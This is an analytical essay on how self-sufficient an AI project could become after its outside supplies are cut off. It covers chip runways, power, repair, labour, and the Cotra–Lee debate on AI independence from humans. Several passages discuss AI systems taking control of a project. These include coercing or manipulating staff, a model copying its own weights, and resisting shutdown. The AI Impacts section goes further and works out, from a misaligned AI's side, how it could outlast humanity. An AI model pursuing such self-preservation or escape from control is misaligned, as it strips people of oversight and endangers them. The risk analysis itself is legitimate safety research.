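# Survival, growth and defence: three thresholds of self-sufficiency for an AI project

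## What are the three thresholds?

An AI project's self-sufficiency is the degree to which it can do without outsiders. An AI project is an organisation that builds and runs frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), together with its models, staff and facilities. People direct these organisations today, but in some scenarios AI systems are in charge. Either way, the project needs chips, electricity, spare parts, labour and some protection against attack, and outsiders provide most of this. They can therefore influence the project by refusing to deliver (a supply cutoff) or threatening to.

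The effect of cutting off an AI project's outside supplies depends on what the project can still do without them. Three thresholds separate the relevant abilities. A project past the survival threshold can keep a minimum useful operation running indefinitely without outside supplies. Past the growth threshold, it can keep raising its capability or its physical capacity without them. Past the defensibility threshold, it can keep operating despite a determined attempt to shut its facilities by force, whether through protection, rebuilding or deterrence. Defensibility is separate from the other two because stopping missiles and making chips require different equipment.

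### The AI production stack

A trained model needs hardware to run on, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces what that hardware depends on. It consists of chips, which combine logic, memory and packaging. Factories make those parts with a short list of specialised tools and materials. The chips and the data centres around them use electricity, and both the chips and the power plants are made from mined and refined minerals. Renewable energy needs minerals too, since solar cells require refined silicon and wind turbines require copper and rare-earth magnets. Data centres also contain transformers, copper cabling and fibre optics (FPRI, *Data Centers at Risk*, 2025), and the clusters that train frontier models need elaborate cooling (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*). All of this, with the people who work in every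 layer, makes up the AI production stack.

Very few firms supply some of the upstream layers. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000 and one with four equal sellers scores 2,500. United States agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. The advanced packaging that AI chips require scores 8,100 and gallium production close to 9,800. A single company makes the machines that print leading-edge chips, so that market scores 10,000.

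Akimitsu points out that an upstream input makes up so little of the final cost that a higher price hardly matters. For a project facing a cutoff, the main danger is losing the input altogether. Akimitsu also finds that refining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ores. So the main thing a project or country lacks is industrial capacity, which it could in principle build.

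Even the United States works with partners on the supply chain. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the chain runs through energy, minerals, components, machinery, manufacturing, data centres, models and apps. He was explaining Pax Silica, a coalition of countries with advanced chip industries that aims to stabilise the chain.

### Stocks and flows

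A cutoff stops deliveries and leaves a project with what it already holds, so the effect depends largely on which inputs are stocks and which are flows. A stock is a quantity on hand, such as installed chips, while a flow has to keep arriving, as electricity and replacement parts do.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrates the difference between stocks and flows. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative world total above 15 million. The chips already installed would remain after a cutoff, but running a 1.9-gigawatt fleet at full load takes roughly 46 gigawatt-hours of electricity every day. Replacement parts are also a flow, but a slow one,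 and a project can stockpile enough power supplies and fans to last for years. A project below the survival threshold has a runway, which is the time it can operate on its stocks.

An AI project can lose a supply it needs for growth and still keep running. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If new chips had then stopped arriving, that growth would have ended, but the existing machines would have kept running.

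OpenAI, however, owns hardly any of these chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic use. OpenAI's main providers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's in 2025 were Amazon and Google. For both companies, computing time is therefore a flow, which the cloud companies can cut off without stopping any hardware deliveries. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are in a different position because their parent companies own enormous fleets of chips.

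Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, a single site that supplies Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The same article relays a comparison with air power, in which a country that buys aircraft it cannot design or build remains dependent on a supplier who can cut it off. After a cutoff, the country could still use the aircraft it owns until spare parts ran out.

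### What counts as crossing

No existing AI project has come near the survival or the growth threshold, so this example is imaginary. A project runs one modest model on crude chips from its own small factory, using electricity from a dam that its crews maintain with parts from their own workshops. If it also produces its own food and metal, it has crossed the survival threshold. A project with ten years of spare chips and fuel has not, because it will stop when those supplies run out.

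The dam project is still short of the growth threshold, because its factory can replace dead chips but cannot increase the total. To cross the threshold, a project would have to build mines, chip factories, power plants and the machines that make them, all faster than they wear out. Sustained growth takes many distinct products, and according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* no single country makes all the essential ones. Better software can also raise capability by getting more out of the same chips. A project with no factory might therefore keep improving for a time after a cutoff, even while its hardware aged.

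A project has crossed the defensibility threshold against an air force if it has scattered and buried its facilities and can rebuild them faster than the attacker destroys them. A project whose computing sits in a few large buildings on one grid connection has not crossed it. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists air strikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes and power cuts among the weaknesses of an AI system that depends on a few data centres. It adds that outsiders would see conventional robotic infrastructure being built and could attack it before it was finished.

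The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats continued operation despite shutdown attempts as a separate capability from working autonomously for long periods. Its examples are copying code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new hardware, and offensive abilities that deter others from regaining control. In February 2026 the report judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks, although in at least one laboratory study a model copied what it took to be its own weights to new servers. Such copying could let a model survive a raid on one building, but it would not solve the problem of supply, because the new servers would also need power and parts and would probably belong to somebody else.

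Each threshold is relative to something, and anyone claiming that a project has crossed one needs to specify what. Survival is relative to a minimum operation. OpenAI's products reach around a billion users, and serving them took roughly half of its computing capacity in 2025. Running one copy of one model for a handful of users would take a tiny fraction of that. But as an operation shrinks, the quantities it needs fall much faster than the number of different things it needs. Making even one leading-edge chip requires a lithography machine, which is why the dam project uses crude chips.

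Whether a project has passed the growth threshold depends on the rate of growth required. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which could draw on much of the world's chip industry, quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. A sealed-off project that expanded by two per cent a year would pass the growth threshold in the weak sense, but it would still fall behind any rival that kept its suppliers. The defence threshold depends on the attacker. A well-guarded data centre may be secure against a criminal gang but helpless against a large state's armed forces. It can be secure against the gang without owning a mine or a power plant, so a project need not reach the thresholds in a fixed order.

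### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

The closest published definition comes from *Self-sufficient AI*, a post of 5 January by Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems with enough chips, industry, power and robots behind them that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

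Cotra's definition, given in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, requires both survival and growth. The AI systems would first have to avoid powering down, which on hardware like today's means operating swarms of robots to repair and eventually replace the power infrastructure and buildings. They would then have to multiply, perhaps at first by making their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects pure software gains to run out, after which the systems would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power sources. The growth she has in mind continues over orders of magnitude until it meets physical limits, so the population would also need new science as old materials and energy sources ran short. A population that stayed the same size for a thousand years would be well past the survival threshold but would not meet her definition.

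Cotra's definition requires very little defence because it supposes that every human is dead, which leaves nobody to attack or cut off supplies. The hazards she mentions are geomagnetic storms and the AI population's own heat and pollution. This suits her purpose of identifying what AI systems would need before they could kill everyone without also destroying themselves. The definition is less suited to a project that has to deal with living governments.

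Cotra addresses resistance to attack separately, in her list of predictions for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence. The list has separate entries, each with its own odds, for self-sufficient AI and "unrecoverable loss of control". The loss-of-control entry describes AI systems that answer to no human or organisation and can withstand even highly coordinated efforts by the US military to destroy them or regain control of them. Another entry covers the near-full automation of AI research. The list is the nearest precedent for the three-way division, though it has no entry for survival alone and does not present the items as thresholds for one project. No published work appears to set out survival, growth and defensibility together. The division combines separate work on supply chains, AI self-sufficiency and resistance to shutdown.

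Cotra's milestone also requires deployment. A developer might build an AI system that could run the whole stack while people still build and repair the power plants. If everyone then died, the system might be unable to build and deploy robots in time to keep the grid up, though she allows that it might find a creative way around this. She sees the deployment requirement as an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to race to automate their own production once AI can do the work, with a delay of no more than a couple of years.

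The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that the physical side would move so fast. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his published debate with Cotra, he brings up Starship, a company whose four-mile-an-hour delivery robots worked well when he visited six years earlier. He wrote then that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a good deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He attributes this to some mixture of repairs, human upkeep and thin margins. One company's record is weak evidence about a whole industry, and chip-making offers far stronger incentives than lunch delivery. But it does show that a machine can work years before it comes into general use, and keeping a power grid running requires machines that are already in general use.

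### People or AI systems in charge

The survival and growth thresholds are both defined by what a project can do without outside supplies, and what counts as outside depends on who runs the project. In a human-run project, the engineers, electricians and guards are part of the project, so it keeps them when supplies are cut off, and their skills count towards each threshold. However, the project has to find food and medicine for them as well as computer chips.

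If AI systems run the project, its human staff may be outsiders whose labour it cannot count on. Suppose a project with its own mines, factories and 50,000 staff has crossed the survival threshold under human direction. Its AI systems then take control and the staff walk out. Without their labour, the project immediately falls below the threshold, even though it still has all its machines.

The staff might stay, for pay or out of fear. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks, and she mentions manipulation and coercion as ways to get infrastructure built. People can leave a human-run project too, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp. The practical test is whether the workers could refuse to work, and whether anything inside the project could replace them if they did.

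Replacing human workers may be hard even with every machine intact. If all the employees of the semiconductor industry vanished and left their equipment and textbooks behind, Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that developers would already have trained AI systems on that work, because automating it is profitable, or that the systems would be capable enough to learn it by trial and error. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

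AI may replace human labour in research well before it does so in physical work. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. In her January predictions, Cotra still thought that progress would practically stop if a company fired its technical staff and left AI research to AI systems. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she compared this with farming, where output would fall to zero without people, however good the tractors. She thought AI research was probably still like that, with AI agents getting stuck within weeks, but she was no longer sure. She expected the change to come later in chip and power production, once developers had deployed AI widely enough and built enough machines for it to operate.

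## How long can a project run after a cutoff?

After a cutoff, a project below the survival threshold runs on its stocks until it can no longer sustain its minimum operation. How long it lasts depends on what it has in stock, how little it can run on and how quickly its equipment wears out. Chips are the easiest input to make estimates for, because a project can count them and operators keep records of how they fail.

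### The runway for chips

Suppose a project has K0 working chips on the day of the cutoff and needs at least Kmin. Each year it loses a constant share d of the chips that still work. After t years it has

K(t) = K0 × e^(−dt)

chips left. The runway T is the time at which this number falls to Kmin. Setting K0 × e^(−dT) equal to Kmin and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(K0 / Kmin) / d

Take an invented project with 100,000 chips that could get by on 10,000. It has a tenfold surplus, and ln(10) is about 2.3. At a loss rate of 10 per cent a year the chips last 23 years, and at 30 per cent they last 7.7 years. (The formula treats d as a continuous rate. If the project instead loses exactly 10 or 30 per cent of its stock by each year's end, the answers are 22 and 6.5 years.)

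Running time grows with the logarithm of the starting stock, so stockpiling more chips helps little once the surplus is large. At a 10 per cent loss rate, doubling the starting stock to 200,000 chips adds only 6.9 years, while halving the loss rate adds 23. A project that expects a cutoff may therefore gain more from running its chips cool and repairing them well than from buying more of them.

The 23 years are a rough guide to what the chips alone would allow, because two of the formula's assumptions skew the estimate in opposite directions. The formula assumes that surplus chips wear out as fast as busy ones. If the project ran 10,000 chips at a time and stored the rest, it would lose only about 1,000 a year at the 10 per cent rate, and the spares would last 90 years if they did not age in storage. The formula also assumes a constant loss rate, but old hardware tends to fail faster, which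 shortens long runways most.

### The first input to run out

A project needs all its inputs at once, so its runway ends when the first one runs out. If the invented project has 23 years of chips but relies on a coolant filter that lasts six months, and it has no spares, its runway is six months. Each spare filter would add another six months and cost very little, so the main danger comes from cheap parts that nobody thought to stockpile.

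Electricity is the most urgent input. AI Impacts, a research group, points out in a blog post that AI systems draw on an external grid. People run the grid's power plants and manufacture replacements for its many parts when they break. A project that buys all its power from the grid would have to stop almost immediately if the supplier disconnected it. Backup generators would keep a large campus running only briefly. A diesel generator yields roughly four kilowatt-hours per litre, so a campus the size of Project Rainier, at about 750 megawatts, would burn about 4.5 million litres a day.

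A smaller operation needs much less fuel. At OpenAI's average of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the invented project's 10,000 chips would need 11 megawatts, or about 66,000 litres of diesel a day. That is still 24 million litres a year. To run for years, a project needs its own power plant, preferably one that uses no fuel, such as a dam or solar farm. These keep running until something in them breaks, while a gas plant stops when its pipeline supply is cut off.

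Cooling comes next, because without it a chip at full load overheats within minutes and switches itself off. Cooling also affects how fast chips wear out. The evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work) that the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered each cabinet from below. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical analysis of Titan's failure records, found that GPUs in the top cage were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage. So a project whose pumps and fans are slowly failing loses chips faster well before the cooling stops.

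Spare parts can keep a project running for months or years, depending on the part. Transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage into what a building can use, may run for decades. But a data centre's staff cannot improvise such large, specialised machines, so the project needs a spare on site before one fails. Small network parts are much less of a worry. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail each month, and 0.051 per cent of those switches suffer a critical error or crash. At that link failure rate, a project with 10,000 links would need about 70 replacements a year, which would fit in a cupboard.

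Repairs that depend on the manufacturer are harder to plan for. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed the vendor to fix them. A project can manage that rate while the vendor is available, but after a cutoff it permanently loses any hardware that its own technicians cannot repair.

Many faults can be fixed without spare parts. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, sorted the maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware accounted for 41 per cent of tickets, the building and its environment for 13 per cent and software for 46 per cent. Staff can deal with software faults from a keyboard, and perhaps AI systems can too. The other 54 per cent may need physical work, parts or both. Sun and colleagues also built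 a warning system. When it caught a GPU fault, it typically did so 17 to 36 hours ahead. That is long enough to move the work to another machine, but the project still loses a GPU if it cannot repair the fault.

### How long AI chips last

Published loss rates for AI chips differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because they measure different events. Many of the most alarming numbers describe interruptions to a training run, in which tens of thousands of GPUs work in lockstep and the failure of one part can stop them all. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a job on 100,000 GPUs, which will probably fail within half an hour even if each network link lasts five years on average. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so with 100,000 links, one breaks about every 26 minutes. Frequent interruptions therefore don't mean that individual parts wear out quickly. A project at its survival minimum has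 little reason to run such a job, because it can serve copies of a finished model from separate machines, so that one machine's failure doesn't stop the others.

Error counts are misleading in a similar way. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues counted 63,253 GPU errors over 855 days on Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois (*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, 2025). About 61 per cent were memory errors of a single type, and one faulty GPU produced 99 per cent of those. The memory faults that probably led technicians to replace a GPU affected six of the 848 GPUs on one measure and four on another. Several other kinds of error require a reset or a reboot.

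The same confusion produced the failure rate of 9 per cent a year that circulated after Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, took the 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures that interrupted 54 days of training and scaled them up to a year, as though Meta had lost a chip each time.

Meta has since published better numbers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions it lists, 214 began in a GPU or its memory. If each server held eight GPUs and every one of those faults killed a GPU, the loss rate would be 3.3 per cent a year. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the server's internal connections, and some of those devices were GPUs. Counting all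 122 would raise the rate to about 5 per cent. Many of these GPUs presumably returned to service after a repair, so the true death rate during training may be lower. Faults that technicians caught outside the job would raise the overall rate.

None of this covers a chip's whole life. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that modern AI data centres have existed for only a handful of years, so the evidence has to come from older machines. Titan is the best documented of these. *SSH-Net* tracks first failures among 19,319 of its GPUs. It records 3,093 that first failed with a memory error the hardware could not correct and 1,127 that first failed by losing their connection to the rest of the machine. About 78 per cent had no recorded failure of either type. If every GPU had been in service for all seven years, the rate of first failures would be about 3.5 per cent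 a year. Some were not, so the true rate was higher, although a GPU can sometimes stay in use after its first failure.

Goedecke wrote his post to rebut a much shorter estimate, spread by Shilov's article, that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. He traced it to an anonymous investor's screenshot of what looks like a paid interview with an unnamed Google architect. He cites two pieces of evidence against it: Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began selling in 2020. Both companies have an interest in long lifetimes, but their claims are on the record. On Titan, over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the well-cooled bottom cages survived three years. At six years, survival there ranged from above 90 per cent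 in the coolest positions to just over 60 per cent in the warmest.

Newer chips may be less reliable, since they draw more power. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that the H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100.

Some short estimates of hardware lifetime reflect when it makes economic sense to upgrade rather than when the hardware fails. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. A company short of electricity might scrap its A100s while they still run well. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* bases its server lifespans partly on the periods over which cloud companies write off their equipment. After a cutoff the project cannot upgrade, so only the hardware's physical lifespan matters.

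The table below puts the main estimates into the runway formula, with the same tenfold surplus as before. Where a source gives a lifetime, the loss rate is one divided by that lifetime.

| Basis of the estimate | Loss per year | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues: every GPU fault in training counted as a dead chip | 3.3% | 70 years |
| Shilov: the same method on Meta's 2024 run | 9% | 26 years |
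| AI Impacts: a GPU life of five to seven years | 14–20% | 12–16 years |
| The unnamed architect: three years at most | 33% or more | 7 years or less |
| IBM's monthly rates in *ReviveMoE*, if nobody could repair anything | 24–60% | 4–10 years |

The 70-year figure is not credible, because no chip has been in service for nearly that long and the loss rate would surely rise. But even under most of the pessimistic figures, a project with a large surplus of chips would have enough to last several years. Power, cooling and parts will usually fail before the chips run out.

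### Labour and the AI Impacts argument

If people run the project, skilled labour is the least urgent input, because staff retire gradually and can train successors. If AI systems run it and the staff leave, labour is the first input to run out. On the Delta supercomputer, for example, one type of GPU error that requires a reset or reboot occurred about five times every two days. An AI system could issue many of those commands, but replacing a dead card or a seized pump requires manual work, as does nearly everything at a power plant.

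The AI Impacts post applies this to the most extreme case, responding to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing to a powerful AI could look like "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". It argues that in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself as well. The data centres would stop with nobody to run the grid, make parts or build chips. Even with power, the GPUs would need replacing after five to seven years, and their supply chain depends on unwritten know-how that engineers pass on through apprenticeship.

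The post then answers four objections. A sufficiently capable AI might work out how to run everything, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. It might test them beforehand, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it hiding its goals. It might enslave or persuade the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, and they are scattered around the world. It might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts grants this but observes that people usually expect an AI to seize power because it has long-term goals, and such an AI must survive to pursue them.

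A commenter under the post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many more. In the commenter's view, the post didn't help answer this because it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooked "obvious partial mitigations". The comment names none, but the runway formula suggests several. The AI could switch off most of its chips and get by on a hundredth of them, so that the stock would last 46 years at a loss rate of 10 per cent a year. It could also stockpile filters and pumps in advance, choose a site beside a dam, or keep a few thousand people alive.

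With measures like these, an AI that was not yet self-sufficient when everyone died would only need to keep running until it had built whatever it still lacked. If its robots could keep one small power station and one data hall going for ten years, it would have ten years to learn chip-making by trial and error. That would still be a gamble, and AI Impacts is right that an AI with long-term goals has reason to avoid it. The argument looks sound for AI systems that depend on today's infrastructure and have hardly any robots, because they would lose power before they could build what they lacked.

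The answer about detection seems weaker because it assumes people would be alarmed to see an AI making chips or running a grid. But Cotra expects companies to give their AI systems this work because it is profitable. The tests would then happen openly as ordinary business, and a misaligned AI would only have to wait.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In a 2026 exchange, Cotra and Lee discussed how soon AI systems could do without human labour. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post in Planned Obsolescence she thought there might be one within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

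Lee and Cotra disagree partly about hands. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for robots because it is mostly physics, but that picking something up without crushing it is hard. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can move in many precise ways, and he does not think any robot on sale comes close. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI would make existing robot bodies far more useful. She would still like to know more about the physical limits, such as whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, though people might first have to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

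Lee is at least as worried about repair, which matters more for survival. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger by itself. The stock of robots would therefore run down. If each robot lasted a week on average and nobody could repair them, a project that started with ten times as many as it needed would have no surplus left after a little over two weeks. The project would need robots that can repair robots, as well as a supply of elbow motors.

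Cotra asked whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling each year, one could extrapolate the trend to the number of robots required. Lee accepted that manufacturing would follow a predictable curve, but he did not think reliability would. He says the software of the self-driving car company Waymo already handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Manufacturing has limits too. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, currently caps output at about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times present production. At that rate, a few million robots would take several years and the 100 million or more that Lee imagines would take two centuries, so his scenario first needs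 many new gear factories.

Lee and Cotra disagree about who would bother to capture tacit knowledge. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated their routine work and keep people to deal with malfunctions. If so, replacing them might not raise output much. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. She expects the pressure to build more factories to make the workers' skills worth automating. That argument is decent for chip factories but less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers further upstream, as their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out. Cotra guesses that general-purpose robots will do those jobs, just as one language model learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

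Cotra and Lee's disagreement over how many people a project would need bears most directly on how long it could run after a cutoff. Cotra guesses that it would take tens of millions today, and says she would love someone to map the stack and count. She asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which about a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks something like that could arrive a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with tens of millions of people. Cotra then suggested millions of robots, with only thousands of humans doing the remaining work, and he did not find that plausible either. He argued that a robot may do 99 per cent of a job in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1 per cent, and the same is true of telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces everywhere.

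Lee may underrate how much a project could leave out if it only needed to survive, because he is describing a modern civilisation and a small AI operation has no use for most of its products. His point about the last 1 per cent still applies. If robots do 99 per cent of the work at a power plant and people do the rest, the plant will run after a cutoff until the first fault that only a person can fix. Automation can therefore make a project much richer without extending the time it could survive alone.

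Cotra tracks how many people an AI population needs partly because that number affects who could hold out against an AI. Once it needs only hundreds or thousands of humans, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain it. She also doesn't rule out a route to self-sufficiency without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks very capable AI would probably find some way, though it might take decades. Much of the gap between 10 years and 50 comes from disagreement about how fast such systems could invent things.

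### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later divided progress towards full automation into three stages, based on what would happen to a sector's output if every human stopped working in it. At adequacy, output would fall, but for the first time not to zero, because the machines could continue some production by themselves. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse. Cotra applies the three stages to both AI research and AI production, meaning the whole production stack, which gives six milestones.

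She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it has not already. Parity in research might follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, with the production milestones after that.

An AI-run project's survival depends on production adequacy. Research milestones affect how good its models become, and software gains can get more out of a fixed stock of chips, but a project with superhuman researchers can still run for only a limited time if it can't replace parts such as pumps. A human-run project could in principle cross the survival threshold without production adequacy, because its own workers would do the production work.

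Adequacy requires only that output stay above zero, while survival requires enough output to replace what wears out. With Kmin chips and a loss rate of d, a project has to make d × Kmin chips a year. For the invented project, that is 1,000 a year at a loss rate of 10 per cent. Suppose a stack makes five million chips a year with people and loses 99.9 per cent of its output without them. The remaining 5,000 would be enough. If it lost 99.99 per cent, the remaining 500 would be too few, and the chips would slowly run out even though the AI systems had reached adequacy. The project has to pass the same test for every part it cannot do without, including transformers, pumps and robots. It also has to control the factories, since Cotra's milestones describe a whole sector and a single company may own very little of it.

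Survival requires less than parity or supremacy. A project could last indefinitely with factories far worse than the ones people run today, as long as they repaired or replaced equipment as fast as it wore out.

It may be hard to tell when a project reaches this point. Cotra notes that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that were only just adequate at it, and the same presumably holds for a power plant or a chip factory. In her January post she expected an ambiguous period in which robots did most of the work, people did odd jobs throughout the stack, and no one knew how replaceable those people were. Suppliers might have to cut the project off to find out whether it had reached this point.

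## Can a project keep improving on the chips it has?

A project cut off from new chips still has its existing ones, and its researchers can find better ways to use them. Effective compute is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled, and the project can train as if it had three times as many chips.

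### Effective compute after a cutoff

Let K be the number of working chips and A the efficiency of the software, so that effective compute is E = A × K. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. After a cutoff the stock of chips shrinks at the loss rate d, which gives

growth rate of E = growth rate of A − d

Suppose the invented project with 100,000 chips loses 10 per cent of them a year while its software efficiency triples every year. Tripling is a continuous growth rate of ln(3), about 1.10. Subtracting the loss rate of 0.10 leaves about 1.00, so effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, each year. After five years the project has 61,000 chips left, but its effective compute is 147 times what it was. Even at a loss rate of 30 per cent, the yearly factor is 2.2. At the 10 per cent rate, effective compute shrinks only if software efficiency improves by less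 than about 10.5 per cent a year.

The project would still grow much more slowly than before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier into factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from larger investment in hardware and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11. A chip cutoff removes the first two, so growth falls from 11-fold a year to 2.7-fold. A rival that kept its suppliers would pull ahead by a factor of four in one year and about 70 in three.

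Better software also lengthens the runway if it lets the project run its minimum operation on fewer chips. But this requires running models more efficiently, and most published estimates of efficiency are about training them.

### How fast software improves

The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. Their interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 times a year with its main statistical model, and its direct comparisons between models give 2 to 400 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower rate, about 1.6 times a year, when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

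Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The interval is wide partly because the methods are fragile. One common method picks a level of capability and tracks how much training compute later models need to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

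The method also counts progress in catching up with existing models, so its estimates overstate the benefit to a cut-off project. Reproducing last year's best model with less compute is a different task from building a better one, and *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that effective compute does not distinguish the two. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, greatly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but a project can't use it to surpass its own largest model when that model is the teacher.

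### Gains that came with larger training runs

During the years these estimates cover, the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year. If software gains depended on that growth, a project with a fixed stock of chips would not sustain the measured rate of improvement.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small models. They removed modern improvements from a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested made the model less than ten times more efficient, and they estimated that other known innovations add less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold for 2012 to 2023, compared with the standard estimate of 22,000-fold. Over eleven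 years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5 times a year.

They attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One is the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The other is a corrected rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data. In their reconstruction of the gains up to 2023, these two changes contribute a factor of about 1,300 and everything else about 2.6. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from a couple that helped more as computers grew.

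*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of how capability, C, depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and training compute, T. In the usual model, C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. In that case, with T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing, because the project lacks the hardware to use the better algorithm.

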